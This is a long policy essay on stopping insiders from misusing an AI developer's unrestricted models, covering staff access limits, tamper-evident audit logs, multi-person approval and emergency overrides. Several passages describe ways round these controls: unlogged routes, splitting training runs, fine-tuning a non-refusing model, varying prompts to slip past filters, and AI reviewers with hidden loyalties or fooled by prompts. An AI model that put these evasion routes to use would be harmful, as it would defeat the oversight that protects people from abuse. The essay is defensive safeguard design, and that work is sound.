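Technical controls can prevent abuse before it happens. The simplest is to give the chief executive no login to unrestricted models, since running a company doesn't require one. The chief executive then has to ask an engineer to use the model for them, and the engineer has to involve a colleague if the live system refuses requests without a second person's approval. A chief executive can still order staff to replace the system, but that takes time and more people will notice that something is going on.

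A plan to misuse the AI is more likely to meet resistance when more people know about it. If each person has an independent 10% chance of refusing to take part or reporting the plan, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two people and 88% with twenty. These figures are optimistic, because a chief executive will pick the two most loyal engineers, and after the first dismissal the others may keep quiet. Fewer people will need to know as AI takes over engineering work.

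Controls that lock a developer's chief executive out of a system can leave a single engineer in control of it. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco, used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny the city control over parts of it. A developer that locks out its chief executive therefore has to make sure that no single engineer can do the same, for example by requiring approval from several people. An independent board can add another check if it learns what is happening and can overrule the chief executive.

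Davidson and colleagues also argue that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. This is plausible, since an executive might abuse an unrestricted model if it took only one message to an assistant, but not if they first had to dismiss the security team. The argument is less reassuring about someone who has already decided to seize power.

### The engineer and the chief executive

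Staff controls do little to stop the employee of an approved customer in order (a), though a careful reviewer might have refused the firm's exemption. A government like the one in order (d) can avoid official channels and recruit an insider, as Saudi officials did at Twitter. The developer then faces the situation in order (b), with a state paying the engineer.

These controls can work well against the engineer in order (b). If the engineer has no standing access to the unrestricted model and needs a colleague's approval to use it, they must deceive or recruit that colleague before the search can start. If the developer only logs and reviews internal use, the engineer needs nobody's cooperation, so the search would probably go ahead and the developer would find out later who ran it. An engineer with permission to fine-tune models may not need the official unrestricted model. Anthropic's August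 2026 Risk Report excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers Anthropic claims to stop, which suggests that a skilled engineer still has a fair chance of success.

The chief executive in order (c) is much harder to stop. A chief executive who has a personal login to an unrestricted model and authority over the people who read the logs needs nobody's help. Without the login, the chief executive needs at least one engineer, and also a reviewer if the system requires one. Either could refuse, and California law gives them some protection if they report the order. But the chief executive can choose both and replace one who refuses, much as Nixon went down the line of officials in 1973 until one complied. The controls developers have publicly described would make the abuse slower and riskier for the chief executive, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

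## Audit logs that insiders cannot quietly alter

An engineer or chief executive who gets past the controls on staff may still leave a record of what they did. But the people best placed to misuse a model often run the computers that hold its records, so they can delete the evidence. A tamper-evident log makes this harder because anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log can detect later deletions or changes.

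### What an entry should contain

Suppose the opposition party discovers the break-in six months later, and investigators want to know whether somebody used the developer's model for it. They need to know who made the request and what approval that person relied on. If the approval was a client's contract for a security test, for example, they can ask the client whether the contract exists.

An entry should also give the exact version of the model and the filters and standing instructions that were active. Without these, nobody can later work out why the model answered instead of refusing. The rest of the entry is the prompt, the answer and, if the model worked as an agent, every command it ran. Anthropic could check its contractors' unfiltered chats for misuse only because it had kept the transcripts.

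A log of requests alone could miss an engineer who switches a filter off for ten minutes, so the developer should log changes to filters and permissions too. It should also log who reads the records, because insiders may be tempted to look through other people's prompts.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file's SHA-256 hash can serve as its fingerprint.

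A developer could give an outsider the hash of every log entry, but the outsider would then have to store millions of them. A hash chain reduces this to one. The developer combines the hash of each new entry with the previous link of the chain and hashes the result:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ H(e<sub>n</sub>))

Here H is the hash function, e<sub>n</sub> is the nth entry, h<sub>n</sub> is the nth link, and ‖ means writing one string after the other. Each link depends on every earlier entry. An engineer who deletes entry 500 from a log of 1,000 can recompute all the later links in a fraction of a second, but the last link will no longer match the one the outsider holds.

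A chain is an inefficient way to check a single entry. To prove that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million, the developer has to supply the hash of almost every later entry, which comes to about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, requires far less data. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines one for a public log of website certificates and illustrates it with seven entries.

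The developer first hashes each entry, which gives L1 to L7. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so L12 is the hash of L1 and L2, and it repeats this until one hash remains:

- L12, L34 and L56 come from the first six entries, and L7 has no partner yet.
- L1234 is the hash of L12 and L34, and L567 is the hash of L56 and L7.
- The root is the hash of L1234 and L567, and it is the fingerprint of the whole log.

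(In the full definition, the developer puts a 0 byte before each entry and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the developer gives the outsider the entry and the hashes L3, L12 and L567. The outsider hashes the entry to get L4, combines it with L3 to get L34, combines that with L12 to get L1234, and combines that with L567. If the result equals the root the outsider already holds, the entry is in the log and nobody has altered it. The outsider learns nothing about the other six entries except their hashes.

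An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of about a million entries takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The developer can also prove that entries have only been added to the log. Suppose an outsider saved the root, L1234, when the log had four entries. Now that the log has seven, the developer sends L567. The outsider combines L1234 with L567 and checks that the result is the new root. If the developer had changed entry 2 in the meantime, it could not find any value of L567 that combines with the saved L1234 to give the new root.

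The proof is a little longer when the old entries do not exactly fill one branch of the tree. If the outsider saved the root at six entries, the developer sends L1234, L56 and L7. The outsider rebuilds the old root from L1234 and L56, then rebuilds the new root from all three. Laurie and colleagues show that such a proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels. For a log of about a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

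### Why outsiders must hold the fingerprints

A hash tree does not protect a log from insiders if the developer holds the only copy of the root. An administrator can change an entry, rebuild the tree and overwrite the old root.

Website security illustrates both the danger of alterable logs and a working remedy. A browser verifies that it has reached the real Google by checking that a company called a certificate authority has vouched for the site's key. In 2011, intruders broke into a Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, and issued at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 users, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar had kept logs on the servers the intruders had breached, so investigators could not rely on those logs to establish which certificates had been issued.

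Certificate Transparency keeps the record of certificates outside the authority that issues them. The authority submits each certificate to public logs run by other organizations, and each log returns a signed timestamp. Major browsers such as Chrome and Safari now reject new certificates that lack these timestamps, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they did not request. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec then found more than 2,600 other improper test certificates through its own checks.

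The log operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log, showing Google a tree without the false certificate and the victim a tree with it. Each tree would pass every test described above. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until somebody adds a way to compare what different people see.

One such addition is a group of witnesses, each of which keeps the latest root and signs a new one only after checking the proof that the log has only grown. If users accept only roots signed by most of the witnesses, the operator cannot maintain two versions of the log unless some witnesses help.

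An AI developer could do the same with its audit log by sending the root every minute to an auditor, a university and a civil liberties group in another country, without showing them any prompts. An engineer would then have less than a minute to delete an entry unnoticed. The witnesses would have to be people whom neither the chief executive nor any single government can replace. They could detect a deletion but not undo it, so somebody else would need a second copy of the log.

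Anthropic states in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it keeps a "tamper-proof log" of every time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, and that reviewers cannot suppress or modify this log. This should deter a curious reviewer. But the policy doesn't mention outside witnesses, so customers have to trust that Anthropic's administrators and executives cannot modify the log either.

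### Missing, false and unread entries

A Merkle tree proves that nobody has changed an entry since the developer logged it, but not that the entry was true. An engineer can falsely give "authorized client test" as the reason for a search, and the log will preserve that entry. Someone who can alter the logging software can make it write false entries automatically. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running, might reveal the change.

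Even a complete and accurate log is useless if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone could find them in the public logs. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders in September 2025 and admitted that its own alerts had failed. (Fina said it had issued them for testing.)

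The hardest problem is an event that is never logged. *The Athens Affair* (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs a case from 2004, when somebody installed hidden software on Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges. The exchanges, made by Ericsson, had a built-in function for court-ordered wiretaps. Ericsson also sold a management program that recorded authorized taps, but Vodafone had not bought it, so the company had no list of approvals to compare with the running taps.

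The hidden software used the wiretap function to copy the calls of more than a hundred people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, to prepaid mobile phones. The intruders could avoid leaving traces by typing a command followed by six spaces, which switched off both the exchange's command log and the alarm that should have sounded when the log stopped.

The taps were discovered by accident. In January 2005, the intruders updated their software, which stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson found the hidden program in March while investigating the fault. Vodafone removed it almost at once, which warned the intruders before anyone could trace them. Much of the remaining evidence was lost because the exchanges kept some logs for only five days and a later upgrade wiped others. The Greek communications privacy authority, ADAE, investigated and fined Vodafone €76 million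 in December 2006.

The intruders had no log entries to alter, so a hash chain would not have helped, but a second record kept by different people might have. An AI developer could compare the requests in its log with the computing time that its data centre measures, and investigate chips that were busy when the log shows no work for them. Like a compute provider's records, this comparison would probably reveal a secret training run but not one afternoon's search for flaws in a mail server.

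### Spies who looked up their partners

In a September 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed twelve substantiated cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Several staff members had looked up partners or former partners.

In 2005, a member of the armed forces searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access. A routine review of the search records caught him four days later. Another employee had listened to foreign women's calls on nine telephone numbers between 1998 and 2003. He came under investigation only after a woman he was sleeping with told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls. A third employee reported herself after monitoring a foreign number she had found in her husband's phone.

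Twelve cases in a decade is a small number for such a large agency, but the inspector general could count only misuse that somebody had discovered. Some cases surfaced through confessions, which suggests that the reviews were missing misuse.

### The FBI's searches and the effect of new checks

The largest body of official data is about the FBI. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection includes those foreigners' messages with Americans, and FBI staff can search it for a particular American.

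An opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, written in April 2022 and published a year later, mentions more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. In one, an analyst searched for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign on the grounds that foreigners were trying to influence it. The Justice Department later found sufficient foreign ties for only eight of the search terms. This search is uncomfortably close to the test orders because it involved a legitimate tool, a plausible security reason and a political target. The department could find the search because it was logged, but only after it had been run.

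Until 2021, a general search of FBI databases included Section 702 data by default for staff with access to it. That year, the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to choose to include the data, and it began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search for an American beforehand. The table shows the annual counts published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, rounded.

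| Year | Search terms about Americans used by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 853,000 |
| 2021 | 2,965,000 |
| 2022 | 119,000 |
| 2023 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 5,500 |
| 2025 | 7,400 |

The 2021 peak exaggerates the effect of the changes, because about 1.9 million of that year's terms came from an investigation in which the FBI searched for possible victims of foreign attacks on critical infrastructure. Without them, the number still fell by nearly 90% between 2021 and 2022. In a report, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, infer that the changes deter unnecessary searches. But they also worry that agents have become reluctant to make proper ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), written by a supporter of the programme.

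The new checks seem to have reduced searches more than the log did. The FBI already kept records in 2020 and 2021, when it searched most freely. The number of searches fell after staff had to take an extra step, give a reason or get approval.

The Justice Department's inspector general found that 98.6% of the FBI's searches for Americans in the year to April 2025 followed the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. But the inspector general also found the FBI's auditing office understaffed, and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

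A compliance rate covers only the searches that someone recorded as searches. An FBI filter let staff narrow results they had already retrieved to a chosen person's messages. In February 2025, the Justice Department told the court that staff had used the filter for searches that the FBI had not properly counted. The FBI switched it off in March and restored it after changes (Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, relaying a report in Wired). Each use is now recorded as a separate search, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

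According to press reports, a further court ruling, dated 17 March 2026, found that staff had used such filters without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law requires. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical opinion piece, argues that these searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. If so, the counts for recent years are too low by an unknown amount. The government had to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September but had not done so by late October, so outsiders cannot yet check how serious the problem was.

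### Customers who want no log at all

A complete log of AI use would contain trade secrets, medical records and lawyers' advice to clients. Many companies therefore negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers once the model has replied. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic may still keep data under its own arrangement when the law requires it, and may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them.

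Governments and litigants also want access to logs. Saudi officials bribed a Twitter employee to look up their critics, but a state can often obtain logs through its courts. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to hand over.

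If an intelligence agency runs a model on its own classified network, the developer's staff may have no right to see the prompts, so the agency's own inspectors have to read the log. The dispute over Section 702 suggests that internal inspection is a weak check when the government can keep the court's criticism secret.

A developer can reduce the conflict by erasing each prompt after, for example, 30 days but leaving its hash in the tree, which would preserve the log's fingerprint. Each entry should include a long random number that the developer deletes with the prompt. Otherwise, someone who suspected that a journalist had asked a particular question could hash that question and look for a match. Scheduled erasure does limit investigations, though, because the opposition party could not use a hash to find out what someone asked six months earlier.

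### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for Mythos and Fable and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, saying it needed them to detect attacks spread across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one gets past the filters, and each attempt may look like a stray error on its own.

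After banks and other regulated companies objected, Anthropic offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention again, giving up the monitoring across requests that it had just called necessary.

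The system entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Participating customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. The records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers, in a sealed form that even the customer's staff cannot read directly (Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026)). The customer must still keep them for 30 days.

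The cloud service runs Anthropic software that does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. If the software finds signs of an attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. Anthropic cannot open the related records, and the customer decides how to respond. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the case files customers receive contain neither prompts nor answers.

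This is a sensible defense against a thief who has stolen a company's login, because the company wants to catch the thief and its staff know what its normal traffic looks like. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company must now provide the staff to review alerts. An attacker who spreads requests over several months might also avoid detection, since the software presumably cannot compare records that the customer has already deleted.

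The arrangement also keeps each customer's records separate. A government that wants a bank's prompts has to approach the bank or its cloud company, and cannot get every customer's conversations from Anthropic at once. But the arrangement makes the customer the main investigator of its own conduct, which is a serious weakness if the customer's management ordered the attack.

The beta also does not cover uploaded files, according to Anthropic's documentation. Batch processing and Anthropic's hosted agents do not run under the arrangement because they depend on stored data. Support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

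OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It would send OpenAI a narrowly defined signal about the type of activity without revealing the prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI could use the signal to decide whether to act against a customer, who could then appeal by sharing details from its own records (Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026)).

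### Who would find out about the break-in

A log cannot prevent the search in order (a), but it could well identify the employee. Anthropic requires data retention in its Cyber Verification Program, except that organizations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program with zero data retention for internal work. If the records are in the firm's own cloud account, the firm's security team has good reason to pursue an employee who acted alone. If the employee's manager gave the order, the firm may close the case, and Anthropic will have an alert but no transcript, though it could still suspend the firm's access.

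A tamper-evident log is most useful against the engineer in order (b). An engineer who uses the developer's normal servers cannot erase the record of the search once witnesses hold the fingerprint, and the personal login on the entry makes the search hard to deny. The engineer could still avoid the log by copying the weights or finding a route that nobody records. To prevent this, the developer has to ensure that the model starts only after the log has accepted the request, much as browsers reject a certificate without a timestamp.

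The chief executive in order (c) could not quietly rewrite such a log, but could decide who reads it, shorten how long the company keeps it, or order an engineer to build an unlogged route. Outside witnesses wouldn't notice the search, because they see only hashes. The log is a threat to the chief executive only if somebody outside the company, such as an auditor or a court, has the right to read it and knows when to look.

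A government that gives an order like (d) may not care that the developer has a record of it. It can classify the record and forbid the developer to discuss it, or run the model on its own network and keep the log itself. The record could still matter if the government loses power or its courts remain independent. President Nixon's own White House tapes led to his resignation in August 1974, but only because the Supreme Court ordered him to hand them over and he obeyed. Someone had erased eighteen and a half minutes of a conversation recorded three days after the Watergate arrests. The erasure was obvious, but nobody has recovered what was said.

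## Approval by several people before a dangerous use

Multi-party authorization can stop a search before it starts, whereas a log can identify who ran it afterward. Many schemes use a k-of-n rule, which requires approval from any k of n keyholders (people or bodies whose approval counts), for example 3 of 5. The FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply once staff had to take an extra step or get approval, which is some reason to expect more from this safeguard than from a log alone.

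### Two people carry out the order, one gives it

The best-known model is the US military's rule for handling nuclear weapons, which the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls the Two-Person Concept. The rule is meant to stop a person acting alone from doing something wrong or unauthorized to a weapon. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task.

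The Air Force requires both members of a two-person team to have passed a reliability screening, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to spot a wrong act promptly. If one of them starts to do something unauthorized, the other must step in at once. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the guard who controls entry to a zone can't pair with somebody inside it. Giving a lone person the opportunity to tamper with a weapon is a violation, even if no tampering occurs.

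In missile silos, the hardware helps enforce the two-man rule. A launch requires two keys, which are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed (The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*).

Military controls on nuclear weapons apply to the people who carry out an order, but not to the US president, who gives it. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs no agreement from military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Officers must then transmit and carry out the order. They could refuse an order they thought illegal, since they have to obey only legal ones, but nobody has to agree that the order is wise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and accidental launches. Reformers now worry more about an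 unwise first strike by a president.

The president's sole authority over nuclear use began partly as a check on the generals, though it left the decision with one person. In July 1945, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the order to drop the first atomic bombs, which President Truman had not initiated. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, argues that Truman's exclusion from much of the planning probably helped persuade him to take control of nuclear use that August. The National Security Council made presidential control official policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

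An AI developer would make the same trade-off if it required every engineer to get a colleague's approval before running an unrestricted model but exempted the chief executive.

### The NSA's locked server rooms

Computer administrators pose a similar problem to weapons crews, because one person can do enormous damage. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems between August 2012 and May 2013 and gave some of them to journalists. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had the same kind of access (The Washington Times (2013)).

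NSA director Keith Alexander announced a two-person rule in July 2013. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and two people would have to enter locked server rooms together. He warned that this would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, Schneier cites the earlier case of John Walker, a US Navy officer who sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union.

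Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the forty security measures the NSA had adopted after the leak. The agency had fully carried out two and partly carried out two more, including the two-person rule for data centres. At sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked. The NSA had told Congress in 2015 that it had completed 34 of the forty measures, but the auditors found that some of those were only partly done at the time.

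The rule was meant to cover users with privileged access, but before the leak the NSA did not know how many there were. Officials said they had tracked these users in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* for April to September 2018 still listed two-person controls for data centres and equipment rooms as "not properly implemented". Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism the following July, six years after Alexander's announcement. The NSA struggled to implement the rule despite a strong motive, a large budget and a recent disaster, so a developer's statement that it has a two-person rule is weak evidence that the rule works everywhere. A rule for server rooms also does little about an administrator who works remotely.

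### Google's and Anthropic's versions

Software can enforce a two-person rule wherever the administrator is working. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a handbook by Google engineers, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe systems that hold a sensitive request until a second person approves it. This prevents some honest mistakes. It also forces an outside attacker who has taken over one employee's account to compromise another employee or disguise the attack well enough to pass review.

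Approvals can be broad or narrow. A broad approval might let an engineer join a group that can change any live server. The approver then knows who will have the power but not what they will do with it. A narrow approval covers one specific action, such as installing a particular settings file, so the approver can be much more confident about what they are allowing.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule for model weights. To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and asks a second person to authorize the request there and then. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that an attacker who takes over one account can reach the weights.

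Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, whom the same document defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Everyone who can make a request under the two-person rule is therefore someone Anthropic does not claim to stop, though the rule may still stop some of them. In May 2025, the company was also still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls and ways to bypass them.

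This is a broad approval in Barrett et al.'s sense. The second person approves a few hours of access for a colleague and has to trust the colleague during that time.

### Which actions should need approval

People can't approve every prompt. If customers send a million prompts a day and two people each spend 30 seconds on every prompt, the reviews would take almost 17,000 hours a day, or more than 2,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Customers would also have to wait, even though most of them only want help with routine tasks such as writing an email.

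Google requires a second person's approval for only a few actions in its office software. According to Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, these include changes to two-step login and account recovery. An intruder could use either change to take over many accounts, while an administrator rarely needs to change these settings. An AI developer could likewise require approval for actions that are dangerous, rare and easy to describe.

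| Action | What keyholders need to see | A way around the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a filter | The customer, the filter and the end date | Fine-tuning another model so that it doesn't refuse |
| Adding a target for a hacking agent | The address, its owner and the owner's consent | Asking for advice and attacking by hand |
| Exporting model weights | The file, its destination and the reason | Taking an old copy from a backup |
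| Starting a large run | The purpose, the computing power and the resulting model | Splitting it into runs below the limit |
| Changing the approval rule | The old and new keyholders, and the old and new k | Replacing a keyholder with a friend |

Adding a target is the step most relevant to an attack on the opposition party's mail server. A security firm could restrict its AI agent's network connection to a list of its clients' addresses, so an employee would have to add the party's address before attacking it. Red Team Access already relies on the organization to confirm that it has the target's approval. A rule requiring approval for new targets could instead make the agent wait for the target itself to approve.

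Approval by several people works much better for an agent that attacks systems itself than for a model that gives advice. An employee could ask the model about flaws in a common brand of mail software without naming the target, then carry out the attack from another computer. The people approving the request would not know whom the employee planned to attack.

The last row of the table is easy to forget, but a protection is of little use if one administrator can remove it and then act freely. In Google Cloud, a "lien" blocks anyone from deleting a project, but some owners could remove the lien first. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* explains how to require several people's approval before anyone removes a lien. An AI developer should require the same approval for removing its misuse filters and for changing the approval rule itself.

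An organization that requires approval also has to control the software that enforces the requirement. Google runs most of its services on a system called Borg, which checks that code has met certain standards, including change review, before allowing the code to access user data (Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*). Without a check like this, an engineer could write a small program that calls the unrestricted model directly, without approval.

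### How many keyholders, and how independent

A simple calculation shows how much protection a k-of-n rule can offer. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer has five keyholders and needs three approvals. Each keyholder has a 2% chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an abuse, and these chances are independent. The rule fails if at least three are corrupt:

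10 × 0.02<sup>3</sup> × 0.98<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.02<sup>4</sup> × 0.98 + 0.02<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0000776

The first term covers the ten possible groups of exactly three corrupt keyholders, the second covers the five groups of four, and the last covers all five. The total probability is about one in 12,900, compared with one in 50 for a single keyholder.

If there is also a 0.5% chance that one superior or government controls all five keyholders, the probability of failure rises to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0000776, or about 0.51%. This is roughly 65 times higher, even though each keyholder is almost as trustworthy as before.

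The next table adds two other rules and the chance that enough keyholders are available, if each can be reached 90% of the time.

| Rule | Failure if keyholders are independent | Failure with a 0.5% chance of common control | Enough keyholders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 50 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.54% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 12,900 | 0.51% | 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 312 million | 0.50% | 59% |

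If the keyholders are independent, requiring all five approvals instead of three makes failure about 24,000 times less likely. With common control, the same change only reduces the risk from 0.51% to 0.50%. Requiring all five also makes the tool unavailable 41% of the time, which is a serious problem for a hospital during an attack. It also lets any one keyholder block a legitimate use, which would take three keyholders under a 3-of-5 rule.

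The developer does much better by choosing keyholders who are harder to control together. If the superior can control only two of the five, an abuse needs at least one more corrupt keyholder, and the total probability of failure falls to about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. That is nearly fourteen times lower than before, with the same number of keyholders and no loss of availability. The keyholders' independence therefore matters more than their number, and the developer can increase it, for example, by drawing them from several institutions.

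These figures also apply only if the developer has fixed the keyholders in advance. If an engineer planning misuse needs one approval and can ask any of 50 colleagues, each with a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is about 64%. The engineer still has to work out which one, and asking the wrong person could expose the plan, though a close friendship may give them a good idea of whom to ask. If the system picks the approver at random, the chance that the approver is corrupt falls to 2%. This usually adds only the few minutes a less familiar colleague needs to understand the request.

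### Habit, bosses and shared computers

Honest keyholders can also approve abuses, partly because reviewing requests becomes routine. Someone who receives forty harmless requests a week may soon stop reading them. If each of five keyholders has an independent 30% chance of mistakenly approving a bad request, at least three will approve it 16% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because a keyholder who sees that two colleagues have already approved a request may feel safe approving it too.

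Barrett and colleagues suggest that people outside the team audit all approvals of a certain type, or a sample of them. A developer could also submit fake requests that keyholders ought to refuse and count how many they approve, much as airports test their screeners with hidden weapons. Auditing approvals afterwards causes no delay, but for the few most dangerous actions, an audit beforehand is worth a wait of several hours.

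Keyholders who work for the same company may also approve a request they know is suspicious. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who doesn't feel able to refuse a manager, a senior engineer or "someone standing over their desk". They recommend that approvers be able to refer a request to a security or investigations team afterwards, and warn that a system is of little value if people cannot really say no.

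Requiring the security team's approval helps against a pushy manager, but that team usually answers to the same chief executive. The developer can address this by also requiring approval from at least one keyholder it can't dismiss. This adds delay, because an outsider knows less about the work and may be asleep when a request arrives. If the outsider needs eight hours to reply, the developer can still use the rule for exporting weights, which it can plan a day ahead, but not for an urgent repair.

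In a large company, the people who approve requests often use the same type of centrally managed computer. Barrett and colleagues point out that an attacker who can break into one of these computers may be able to break into several or all of them. The attacker could then approve their own request in other people's names. Google's engineers therefore recommend a further confirmation on a well-protected phone for very risky operations, which takes only seconds. It doesn't protect against a corrupt insider, who can confirm their own request, unless the developer also requires a second person's approval.

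### Emergency overrides

Every approval system needs a fallback for when it breaks down or the keyholders can't be reached. The Air Force allows deviations from its two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but it doesn't count war exercises as emergencies.

Google's engineers call an override that can completely bypass the authorization system a "breakglass" mechanism, after fire alarms kept behind glass. Barrett and colleagues would limit it to the team that keeps a service running and would monitor every use. For one kind of override, they would also require staff to be in a specially secured room. Colleagues can review the previous week's overrides at a team meeting, since they know the work well enough to notice if someone keeps opening a system they don't need. But an override can become an everyday shortcut if nobody takes these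 reviews seriously.

An emergency also gives people a good excuse to skip the approval step. A chief executive could say that foreign hackers are attacking through the opposition party's server and that there is no time to consult the keyholders. A review a week later would come too late to prevent the misuse.

One way to limit this risk is to treat restoring a safeguard differently from removing one. Any authorized employee should be able, without approval, to suspend a customer or switch a filter back on, since a mistake does limited harm and a colleague can reverse it. Switching a filter off should still need a second person, even in an emergency. If any one of three colleagues on call can approve, and each answers 90% of the time, only one request in a thousand goes unanswered. The delay is then a few minutes, although the company has to keep three people on call at night. The override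 should also expire automatically, because people often forget to switch the filter back on after an emergency.

### Approving what one cannot inspect

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The exchange kept the money in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer. The thieves had tampered with the software that the signers used to view transactions. It displayed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

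None of the signers had to be corrupt, and a fourth or fifth person looking at the same false display would probably have signed too. The display was a single point of failure, as is a superior who controls every keyholder.

An approval rule for an AI tool could fail in the same way. The keyholders might see a request for a "security test of client's mail server" while the system receives the address of the opposition party's server. A request could also be accurate but incomprehensible to the keyholders. If an AI agent asks to run 5,000 lines of code it has just written, a keyholder who can't read code is only approving the summary at the top.

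Each keyholder should check the request on a separate device, with software from another source, to guard against a false display. The device should show the exact instruction the system will carry out, and the approval should cover only that instruction. If anyone changes the target by even one character, the system must get new approval. Cryptographic signatures can enforce this, but only if the keyholder's device accurately shows what it is signing. A careful check might take a few minutes.

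Requests that keyholders can't understand are harder to deal with. The Air Force requires each member of a team to be able to detect a wrong act, and a developer could require the same of its keyholders. Keyholders can meet this requirement when a request is short and has a named target and an end date. For a large training run, experts may need days to examine the code and data, and even then they might miss a hidden loyalty. The developer can save time by approving a few standard procedures in advance, so that experts only examine departures from them.

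Five copies of one AI model do not provide five independent approvals, though developers may be tempted to let AI do the checking instead of people. If somebody has built a hidden loyalty into the model, or has found a prompt that fools it, all five copies may approve. They are also no more independent of the chief executive than the staff who train them. AI review could still catch errors that a tired person would miss, and it takes very little time. In 2025, Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files.

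### The four test orders under an approval rule

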